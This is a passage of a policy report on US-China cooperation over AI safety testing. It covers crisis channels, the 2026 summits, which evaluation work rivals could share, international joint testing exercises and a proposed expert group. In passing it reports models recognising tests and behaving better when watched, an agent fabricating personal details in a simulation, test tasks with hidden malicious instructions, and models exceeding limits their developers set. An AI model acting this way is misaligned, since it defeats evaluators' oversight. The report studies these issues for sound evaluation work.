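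Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. Sun thinks it could help even without much trust, because the governments need only recognise that they share a vulnerability. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the channel is achievable but doubts that officials will use it effectively. Harjani also points out that it excludes private companies, although they would usually be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

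Past experience supports doubts about whether China would use a crisis line. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though a line existed. Clear technical rules for AI alerts would not prevent such a refusal, though they might make it harder to justify.

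### Shenzhen

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit would advance the SI Dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times quoted him as hoping to exchange ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also planned to exchange testing practices, which was the closest any official had come to proposing technical work. He did not say which American agency would take part or whether the exchange would include test questions and results. CAISI would be the obvious choice, but it belongs to Lutnick's department, which also writes the export controls on chips.

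Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told an American television network that they both favoured at least some minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese account, published by Xinhua, includes Xi's call for "communication and coordination" on AI's risks but does not mention minimum safeguards, the exchange of test methods or a round of the AI Dialogue.

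The agreement on military AI that Bessent announced the next day is also vague. In the sentence AsiaOne quoted, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a missile defence system that has only seconds to react, but the second might not. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the leaders accepted. If Beijing confirms the agreement, even the narrower version would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

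### Rivalry around the talks

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The accused included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The agencies said the companies used distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless.

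The chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that Washington had limited their remote use of better ones. He argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against Chinese models. Chinese officials say they take safety seriously but object to measures that would keep their companies from catching up. Many in Beijing therefore have reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is meant to preserve the American lead.

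Trump also opposes the kind of rules that a safety dialogue might lead to. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that they had differed in the same way when they met in Washington. Earlier that month, when the head of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

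These disputes do not rule out the modest exchange Bessent described, because neither country has to regulate anything to compare test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend limiting the talks to shared technical risks and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Meetings also went ahead shortly after both the copying charges and the chip restrictions, but both presidents were trying to improve relations at the time, and the dialogue has not faced anything like the rupture of 1980.

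### Has the dialogue begun to work?

The governments promised another exchange in or by November. Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have reported a separate session, a list of participants or any results. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

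The Board of Trade, which the same governments set up in 2026 to negotiate tariff cuts, has moved faster than the AI Dialogue. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that its working group on agriculture would meet soon. The AI Dialogue has two lead officials, but the governments have not publicly named a working group or any technical staff for it. They also have not said who would answer the incident channel or announced that it is operating.

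The SI Dialogue resembles the loosest form of cooperation that the United States and the Soviet Union tried, official talks without a shared technical task. The incident channel is closer to the hotline of 1963 than to a joint technical body, because it is meant to pass messages. An exchange of testing practices would be a step towards parallel research with shared results, provided that testers swapped methods they actually used. Individual scientists already collaborate more closely than that when they write papers together, but without a standing body or a mandate from their governments.

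The American and Chinese governments are not publicly known to have begun any joint technical work. They have not announced a shared test, a common set of measurements, or a team of experts to produce either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

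## Which AI safety research could rivals share without strengthening each other?

American and Chinese officials have talked about exchanging ways to test AI models, but neither government has said which tests it means. What they share matters because a test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons contains some of the dangerous knowledge itself, while a shared definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing.

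### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a state that works on AI safety with a rival. The research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It may help the rival catch up, either through the results or through the know-how its scientists gain. It may expose secrets outside AI. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks needs details of those networks. A hostile partner may use the project for sabotage, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in shared software.

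They rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
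| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is well suited to sharing because it mostly checks claims that someone has already made. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model does nothing to improve the model. Partners can also agree beforehand on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another's surveillance aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Hardware is riskier because designing a device to monitor AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector who enters a data centre to count them also sees how its owner guards the building. A state could also hide a backdoor in jointly written verification software and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest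 developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as rules for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They carry the least risk because they record what both countries already know, but for the same reason they add little new knowledge. Governments also sometimes use standards bodies to promote their own industries.

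Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and research software, is risky to share because a computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are risky because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test can also improve its performance in use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since added that phrase to their models' standing instructions.

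Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not advise against the other two. They did not compare benefits, so a low risk rating means only that the work would reveal little of use to a rival. They also rate evaluations as a single area, although a test of school arithmetic and a test of virus engineering carry very different risks.

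### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government rules, company white papers and technical reports on models. They marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance, then graded agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

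Agreement was strong on the danger of unreliable systems, on telling users more about the AI they deal with, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting outside experts and companies. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, evaluations and adversarial testing (trying to make a system misbehave). It was weak on privacy and legal liability.

Even where the two countries moderately agree about a risk, an American and a Chinese laboratory could publish safety scores that measure different things. Documents from both countries mention chemical hazards, for example. But a research institute under China's industry ministry listed hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, so its evaluation was mainly about what a model will write. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model helps someone build a weapon, compared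 with what they could find on the internet.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. They would limit talks on technical standards to ordinary product safety. Their American evidence is dated because much of it came from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has rescinded. They also admit that dialogue would not necessarily be most valuable where the governments have common ground.

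### Would non-technical exchange be safer?

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the US think tank RAND, recommends keeping mostly to non-technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It warns that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

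RAND accepts as partly true the objection that China's skilled researchers will soon discover most of these techniques anyway, but it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. It also concedes that non-technical help can have a "seatbelts and brakes" effect, in which a driver with better brakes goes faster. China might put its AI systems into weapons sooner if it became more confident in them.

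Non-technical exchange may also achieve less. Two governments can agree that no model should help terrorists make a pathogen, but they need a test to settle whether a particular model does. Daniel Castro of ITIF, another American think tank, therefore wants joint research and adversarial testing as well as incident reporting, and argues that none of this requires the countries to have similar laws. RAND responds that early contact builds the relationships that closer cooperation would need later. The history of nuclear security work in Russia supports this, but only because the scientists there went on to do practical work. AI talks that never reached a shared test would probably produce little of substance, like several of the science agreements of the 1970s.

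### What each country would have to disclose

The division between technical and non-technical work is a poor guide to secrecy. A detailed incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, while a joint test of an open-weight model may reveal very little. It is more useful to sort the candidates by what each country would have to hand over:

| Candidate | What a country must disclose | Prospects between rivals |
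|---|---|---|
| General evaluation methods | How it writes, runs and scores tests on harmless subjects | Good |
| Results on open-weight models | Scores, settings and preferably full records | Good if the subject is harmless |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, in enough detail to act on | Good for definitions, harder for full reports |
| Verification tools | The method, and sometimes details of chips and data centres | Good for open software, harder for hardware |
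| Tests on closed frontier models | Access to the model, or unpublished results | Poor |
| Dangerous test content in biology or cyber | Material that could help an attacker | Very poor |

Thurnherr (2025) made a similar classification in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, covering the British and American institutes and their partners in other countries. She would share evaluation standards, testing software and incident definitions by default. Detailed evaluation methods and most results fall into a grey area, partly because criminals could also use a method for drawing out a dangerous capability. She would not normally share access to unreleased models, results from tests on them, or reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, except perhaps with a particularly trusted ally. Governments have even more reason to withhold these things from a rival.

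Results on open-weight models are a promising place to start because both countries already have the models, so a joint test would mainly reveal how skilled each side's testers are. Incident reports are more awkward to share. If American officials warn China that AI agents escaped through a flaw in widely used software, they help China protect its networks, but they also tell Chinese intelligence about the flaw.

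### Closed models and dangerous questions

Testers can judge a closed model's abilities more accurately if they can switch off its safeguards or see its internal workings, but that access also makes it easier to copy or steal the model. Pre-release test results can show competitors which lines of research are worth pursuing. Thurnherr adds that a company may stop cooperating with its own government's testers if it thinks they pass on its secrets. An American official who wanted to share such results with China would need the company to trust both governments.

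Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that receives them on its servers could read them and train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting evaluators as well as model owners, and finds that current methods do too little for evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private, but rivals would still have to agree on whose chips and software to trust.

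Dangerous test content is even harder to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, explains that tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computers. Someone could learn from these or use them to train a model. Deleting the answers would help only partly, since the questions show which steps the testers consider important.

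ISED recommends describing how testers made and checked a sensitive test dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples, and giving the contents only to vetted recipients who need them. This resembles the Corson panel's advice in 1982 to guard a few sensitive subjects and leave the rest open. American and Chinese testers could compare general approaches this way, but neither could reproduce the other's score.

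### Measuring a model and measuring an explosion

Western stations could detect seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests without Moscow's permission, but a closed AI model emits no comparable signal. Outsiders need access to the model or have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. Open-weight models are the exception, and they are easier to study than bombs in one respect, because testers can run the same model thousands of times.

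AI tests are also harder to interpret than seismic readings. The American and Soviet experts of 1959 disagreed about how large certain explosions looked, but each explosion had released a definite amount of energy. A model has no single level of ability in the same sense, because its score varies with the prompts and tools it is given. Seismologists could also calibrate their formulas against explosions of known energy. AI testers have no reference model whose hacking ability they know except through other tests, though they can compare a model's score with what people achieve on the same tasks.

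Rock also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, unlike the models that detect tests. A model may even recognise a test without mentioning it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, the international network of government testing institutes, formerly the network of AI safety institutes. If models behave better when they recognise tests, running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error, just as more readings could not correct a wrong assumption about the rock under Semipalatinsk.

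That rock also stayed the same for the decades it took to agree on the right correction. AI developers replace their models within months, and a company that hosts a model can change how the model runs without renaming it. By the time American and Chinese testers agreed about one model, hardly anyone might still be using it. Their agreement would remain useful only if the same methods worked on the next model.

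### What friendly governments found when they tested together

NAAIMES still does not include China, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve their methods, and even these friendly governments got different results from the same model.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and met weekly to compare their work. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The American team measured a score of 96.4 per cent, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9, although all three had given the model eight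 worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams found the cause only after they had exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. The corrected Singaporean score was 96.2 per cent.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers:

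| Team | What it gave the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

All of these scores are correct. The British team measured how well the model did with little help, while the American team learned more about what it could do with careful prompting. A government that wanted its own country's model to look harmless could choose the simpler prompt and report the result honestly.

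The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published its results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not.

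*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in full. In one half, the teams gave two models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others made an innocent request but contained a hidden malicious instruction or a risk the agent should notice. Human graders decided whether the agent had acted safely. The larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller, open-weight one 23 per cent.

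Two other AI models graded the same records. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

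A safe result could also be misleading. In the tests for leaks of private information, the smaller model passed about 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the records and concluded that the model was often failing to use its tools in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Some agents also noticed that the test was a simulation. One made up personal details for a false US Social Security number application, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly".

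In the other half of the exercise, British, Australian and European Union testers gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of several hacking puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The closing summary contradicts the detailed results about which model did worse, and a rival government might have suspected that this mistake was deliberate.

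### When does a gap between two scores mean anything?

In a hypothetical example, an American team and a Chinese team test the same open-weight model. Each team independently draws 200 tasks at random from the same large pool and lets the model try each task once. The American team reports that the model solved 62 per cent of its tasks, and the Chinese team reports 54 per cent. Chance alone could produce this gap, so it doesn't show that either team made a mistake or cheated.

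But the teams used different tasks, and one may have drawn an easier set. The standard error shows how much the gap between their scores would typically vary by chance:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks:

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 0.08 is about 1.6 standard errors. If the teams' methods were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Neither government should accuse the other on that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the methods were equivalent, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.18.

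With 1,000 tasks each, the same scores would be 3.6 standard errors apart, and chance would be a poor explanation. Another improvement, which requires fewer tasks, is to give both teams the same 200 and compare the results task by task. At the same scores, the Americans would solve 124 tasks and the Chinese 108, a difference of 16. If 18 tasks succeeded only for the Americans and 2 only for the Chinese, something in their methods almost certainly differed. If 48 succeeded only for the Americans and 32 only for the Chinese, chance could still explain the gap.

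Statistics can show that two methods probably differ, but not which difference caused the gap. The teams therefore have to agree on their methods before they start. These are the main things to settle, based on guidance from NAAIMES, with examples of what can go wrong:

| What to agree on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and settings | The same model may perform worse on one company's servers |
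| Prompts and worked examples | SQuAD2.0 scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Length limits and answer extraction | Singapore's GSM8K score was 6.3 points too low |
| Tools and test environment | A wrong file name made a model fail 4 of its 10 attempts at one puzzle |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | On one set of puzzles, about half had both successes and failures |
| Graders and scoring rules | AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks |
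| Safeguards on or off | A refusal may look like a lack of ability |

NAAIMES says teams should always use the same scoring but need not use the same prompts. If the aim is to measure the most a model can do, each team may use the prompts that work best. Teams should develop those prompts on separate practice tasks, because prompts adjusted to the final tasks would inflate the score. They should also write down their plan before seeing any results, so that neither can choose a more convenient method afterwards.

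American and Chinese testers also need to agree on what records to exchange if their scores still differ. The Group of Scientific Experts faced a similar choice between sharing readings and sharing whole seismic waveforms. In AI testing, the equivalent of the waveform is the full transcript of what the model did. The American, British and Singaporean teams resolved their GSM8K discrepancy by reading transcripts, which were harmless because they covered school maths problems. Transcripts of a successful hacking test would contain working attacks, so American and Chinese testers would be reluctant to exchange them and might never find out why their scores differed.

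## Which features could a joint AI safety body copy?

American and Chinese testers who get different scores need a place to exchange transcripts and argue about them. Neither government has set one up, but researchers and think tanks have proposed several, ranging from an exchange of advice to a laboratory that would build the world's best AI model.

### An institute, a laboratory or an exchange of methods

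In a 2024 article in The National Interest, *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposed an institute modelled on IIASA. The US and Chinese governments would fund it together, and it would hire leading researchers from around the world. It would do only non-secret research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If that proved too ambitious, each government could fund safety research at home, and the researchers would meet once a year.

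De Luca-Baratta argues that espionage never became a major problem at IIASA because its research was open. The institute had little to steal, but suspicion of spying still hurt it, since Reagan gave espionage as one of his reasons for withdrawing the US. The fallback plan has a different weakness, which is that it relies on separate national teams. The Clean Energy Research Center did the same, and its teams invented very little together.

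In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two governments merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They argue that because a model can be copied at almost no cost, the other country would catch up at once if the leader shared its best model, and neither would gain from racing. But neither country could trust a promise to share, because the other might secretly keep a better model. Goldstein and Salib would therefore make the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that both countries could be sure they were at the frontier. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and each country would get roughly half of the computing power needed to run the models.

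The proposal addresses a real danger, because a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to spend less on safety. But it works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone else. Other companies would keep competing, and either government could start a secret project using what its researchers had learned at the laboratory. Sharing computing power equally would also require reversing American chip policy. Cooperation this close has no Cold War precedent, since American and Soviet laboratories never designed a weapon together.

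RAND's 2026 proposal is about preparing for cooperation that may become possible later. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the proposal assumes that the United States benefits from keeping this option open, and suggests five lines of work for doing so. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, has a more specific plan of this kind, which would use the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

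A government can make such preparations at little risk, but planning alone does not create relationships between experts. American and Russian weapons scientists already knew one another when they began securing uranium together in 1994.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share their methods for testing models but not the results. Their experts would discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, and how to use AI models as testers. They would also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether a model helps people make dangerous substances. Each country would keep its prompts and biological details secret. The experts could compare safeguards that work outside a model, such as content filters, but would not discuss the model's inner workings.

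Knight and Singer cite as a precedent the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Foreign scientists objected, and international bodies encouraged China to tighten its rules, many of which now match European and North American ones on paper. China made these changes without a joint body, but only after the scandal had embarrassed it.

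The main difficulty with their plan is that testers may need to see each other's findings to understand each other's methods. General advice would not have explained the gap between the American, British and Singaporean scores in school maths. As a rule of thumb, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary. This is sensible in principle, but nobody can yet measure safety as a percentage that both governments would accept.

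### Proposals from China

Chinese experts have suggested similar exchanges, such as the joint or parallel exercises Xiao Qian proposed. China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, published a call for "cross-benchmarking", in which the two countries would test advanced models against common measures. According to a Tsinghua CISS commentary, however, the Chinese government has not published a clear agenda for the official dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

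China's largest institutional initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, WAICO should make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and that Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the needs of developing countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also promised 5,000 training places over five years.

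WAICO may be useful to countries that want training and a say in how AI develops. It is poorly suited to joint testing with the United States, which Chinese reports do not name as a founding member. China also hosts it, so an American team would be the guest of a rival, an arrangement IIASA's founders took care to avoid.

### Ten features and the conditions they need

| Feature | Where it worked | What it needs today | Does the condition hold? |
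|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | IIASA in Austria | A country both accept, and lawful access to computers there | Partly |
| Non-governmental form | IIASA | Members that can continue without government support | In the US, hardly in China |
| Equal dues | IIASA | Similar ability to pay and to benefit | Yes |
| Right to choose scientists | IIASA | Visas and permission to travel | Weakly |
| Open publication | IIASA | A subject that is safe to publish | Yes, for general methods |
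| Second source of funds | IIASA's American member, 1983 | Independent donors | Mainly in the US |
| Narrow, measurable tasks | Smallpox eradication | A measure both accept | For some tests |
| Trial runs before a treaty | Group of Scientific Experts | Material both can test | Yes |
| Tests on each side's own ground | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Consent of whoever owns the models | Not for closed models |
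| Interface documents | Apollo-Soyuz | Agreed formats and scoring rules | Yes |

### Host, legal form and money

Austria suited IIASA partly because it could exempt the institute from tax without a treaty. The host of a joint AI safety body would have to admit scientists from both countries and have good relations with each. Singapore is a plausible choice because its testers have worked with American and British testers, and Chinese laboratories contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could act as a bridge because its AI Security Institute has the necessary expertise, but Beijing may not regard such a close American ally as neutral. China has said that the United Nations should lead on AI, but *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) points out that the Trump administration has aggressively dismissed global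 governance of AI.

American chip restrictions also cover rented computers abroad, so a Chinese team could have trouble using advanced chips in a neutral country such as Singapore, even for a test that both governments had approved. It would be simpler for each country to run the tests on its own machines.

IIASA's non-governmental form avoided the question of recognising East Germany, and later let an American member stay after the White House withdrew. The United States and China already recognise each other, so a joint AI safety body would need this form only to protect against a government's withdrawal. American universities and academies could stay if their government left, but Chinese institutes would need official permission. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, has said that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top", China Daily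 reported. A mixed form may therefore suit both countries. The governments would approve the body's task in writing, and technical institutions would be its members.

Equal dues, which put the two large powers on the same footing at IIASA, would be easy to arrange today, and both governments could afford a small group. Alternatively, each country could pay its own costs, as the American and Chinese weapons laboratories did in the 1990s. The two countries' experts could also learn from each other. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent early in the year.

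American foundations kept the United States in IIASA in 1983, and foundations already pay for private dialogues on AI. Companies could contribute too, but people would trust the results less if a developer had paid for tests of its own models. Chinese institutes depend more on the state, so their leaders, like Gvishiani in Moscow in 1982, would probably need powerful allies more than private money.

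### Scientists and publication

A new body could ask for the right to turn down weak candidates, which IIASA's director had, but it could not make a government issue a visa or let a scientist travel.

The right to refuse a nominee would be useful even for a body with no permanent staff. Participants in unofficial AI dialogues say the technical experts they need are often absent, according to *MAD problem*, a press article about the talks. Knight and Singer write that in the official talks of 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chips. Requiring every member to have personally run model evaluations would prevent this mismatch.

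Open publication would leave spies with little to steal, as it did at IIASA, and would avoid most American export controls. Testers could publish general methods and results on harmless subjects, but not test questions about making pathogens or attacking networks. An open body would therefore have to leave some of the most important dangers out of its work, at least at first.

### Tasks that both countries can measure

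WHO could count smallpox cases, but AI testers have no agreed way to measure safety. They can count correct answers, completed tasks and refusals. At the Brookings discussion that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they detect a test. These subjects matter more than school maths but are much harder to score, so a new group would benefit from practising on easier ones first.

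A joint project needs to produce a result that people need, as well as having a narrow task. The US-Soviet metrology group had many narrow projects but did almost nothing. The need for better AI tests is easier to see. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all acted outside the limits their developers or testers had set. Developers in both countries would benefit from knowing how to build a test environment that keeps models within its limits.

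Engineers could write interface documents for such tests without a political agreement. *MAD problem* reports that Baidu and other large Chinese developers have adopted open-source code, written by Anthropic's engineers, that governs how AI agents communicate. These developers could inspect and use the code without revealing their own models. A test document could similarly fix the tasks, permitted tools, record format and scoring, while letting each laboratory choose its own equipment. The main document on the Apollo-Soyuz docking gear needed five updates. A document for AI tests would probably need more frequent updates, so testers should report which version they used with every result.

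### Private companies own the frontier models

In 1988 each government could let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion because it owned both the bomb and the test site. Governments do not own the leading AI models. American companies have no obligation to admit Chinese testers, and are especially unlikely to while US agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. The German Marshall Fund notes that the Trump administration has a nominally voluntary review of American models before release. But a company that shows its model to the US government has not agreed to share it with China.

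Singer (2026) recommends bringing companies' technical experts into the discussions while staying alert to the companies' interests. These experts could tell officials which tests are practical, though they wouldn't necessarily give anyone access to a closed model.

Open-weight models largely avoid the problem because both countries can run them without the developer's help. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the two governments increasingly share an interest in overseeing the most capable of these models. A group that tested only open-weight models would work some months behind the frontier, so a new danger might appear in a closed model first. The group could still develop methods that each government later used privately on closed models.

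### Can a joint body keep up with AI?

IIASA took six years to negotiate, and an AI model can be out of date in six months. That is a strong argument against founding a new institute with a charter, a building and permanent rules about dues and voting, but a much weaker one against a limited technical project. In 1986 American scientists set up their first seismic station in Kazakhstan six weeks after the NRDC signed its agreement with the Soviet academy, without founding an organisation first. More recently, the international network of government AI testers published the results of its third joint exercise about nine months after starting its first.

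The Group of Scientific Experts ran three trials in about eleven years. A group on AI would have to work much faster, and its methods would have to remain usable as new models replaced the ones it tested. But it could copy the practice of running trials before governments negotiate limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. One of his reasons was that negotiators lack the necessary data, which repeated trials could begin to provide.

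The governments could also use the results without a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 the United States and China each already favoured human control over nuclear weapons for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only the timing and context of announcing it. Similarly, each government could adopt a joint test method because its own testers found it useful.

### Do the cases prove that these features caused success?

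The famous cases are mostly successes, so a fair test must also check whether the failures had the same features. The metrology group worked with published methods. The US-China laboratory exchange had a narrow programme, equal partners and a successful demonstration in July 1998, but it collapsed within a year. The Clean Energy Research Center had careful written rules about ownership. None of these features guaranteed success, though each may have made it more likely.

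Other projects failed before they started, such as the American seismic station planned for Obninsk and the 12 stations that members of Congress proposed in 1987. Many similar proposals probably left little trace in the archives. The success rate was therefore lower than any list of completed projects suggests, which is a reason to begin with an inexpensive project.

Cooperation may also have followed better relations instead of causing them. IIASA and Apollo-Soyuz began during détente, and the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions when Reagan and Gorbachev were already reaching agreements. These cases provide little evidence that a technical project can repair a bad relationship. But the Group of Scientific Experts and the American experiments on Soviet satellites continued through the worst years of the early 1980s, so work that had already begun could continue without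 good relations.

The evidence from US-China cooperation on AI is similar but weaker. The China Focus prize essay argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. This is one graduate's interpretation, and writing papers together is easier than exchanging test records. The two presidents are currently on fairly good terms, so this may be a good time to start a joint group, but the group should promise better measurements rather than better relations.

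### A modest expert group

The Cold War cases suggest that the most modest workable body would be a group of experts that repeatedly tested open-weight models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed this design.

The group might have eight experienced testers from the United States, eight from China and four from Singapore and other countries that both sides accept. American members could come from CAISI, the government's testing centre, and from universities. Chinese members could come from Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua. An American and a Chinese expert would co-chair the group. Its scientific secretary would come from a third country, like Frode Ringdal of Norway, who held that post in the seismologists' group. Diplomats could observe but would not decide how to run a test.

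Members would have to come from institutions that can do the work and use the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on agreements, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

**Host and funding.** Singapore would host the meetings and a secretariat of three or four people. Each country would pay its own testers and run the models on its own computers. The two governments would split the secretariat's costs equally, and a foundation acceptable to both could hold a year's budget in reserve. The US-China laboratory exchange of the 1990s was similarly small.

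**First-year tasks.** The group would test one American and one Chinese open-weight model, so that neither country's developers were the only ones under scrutiny. It could run three trials:

| Months | Trial | Result the group should produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Both teams give the same harmless tasks to the same models | An explanation of every large gap between scores |
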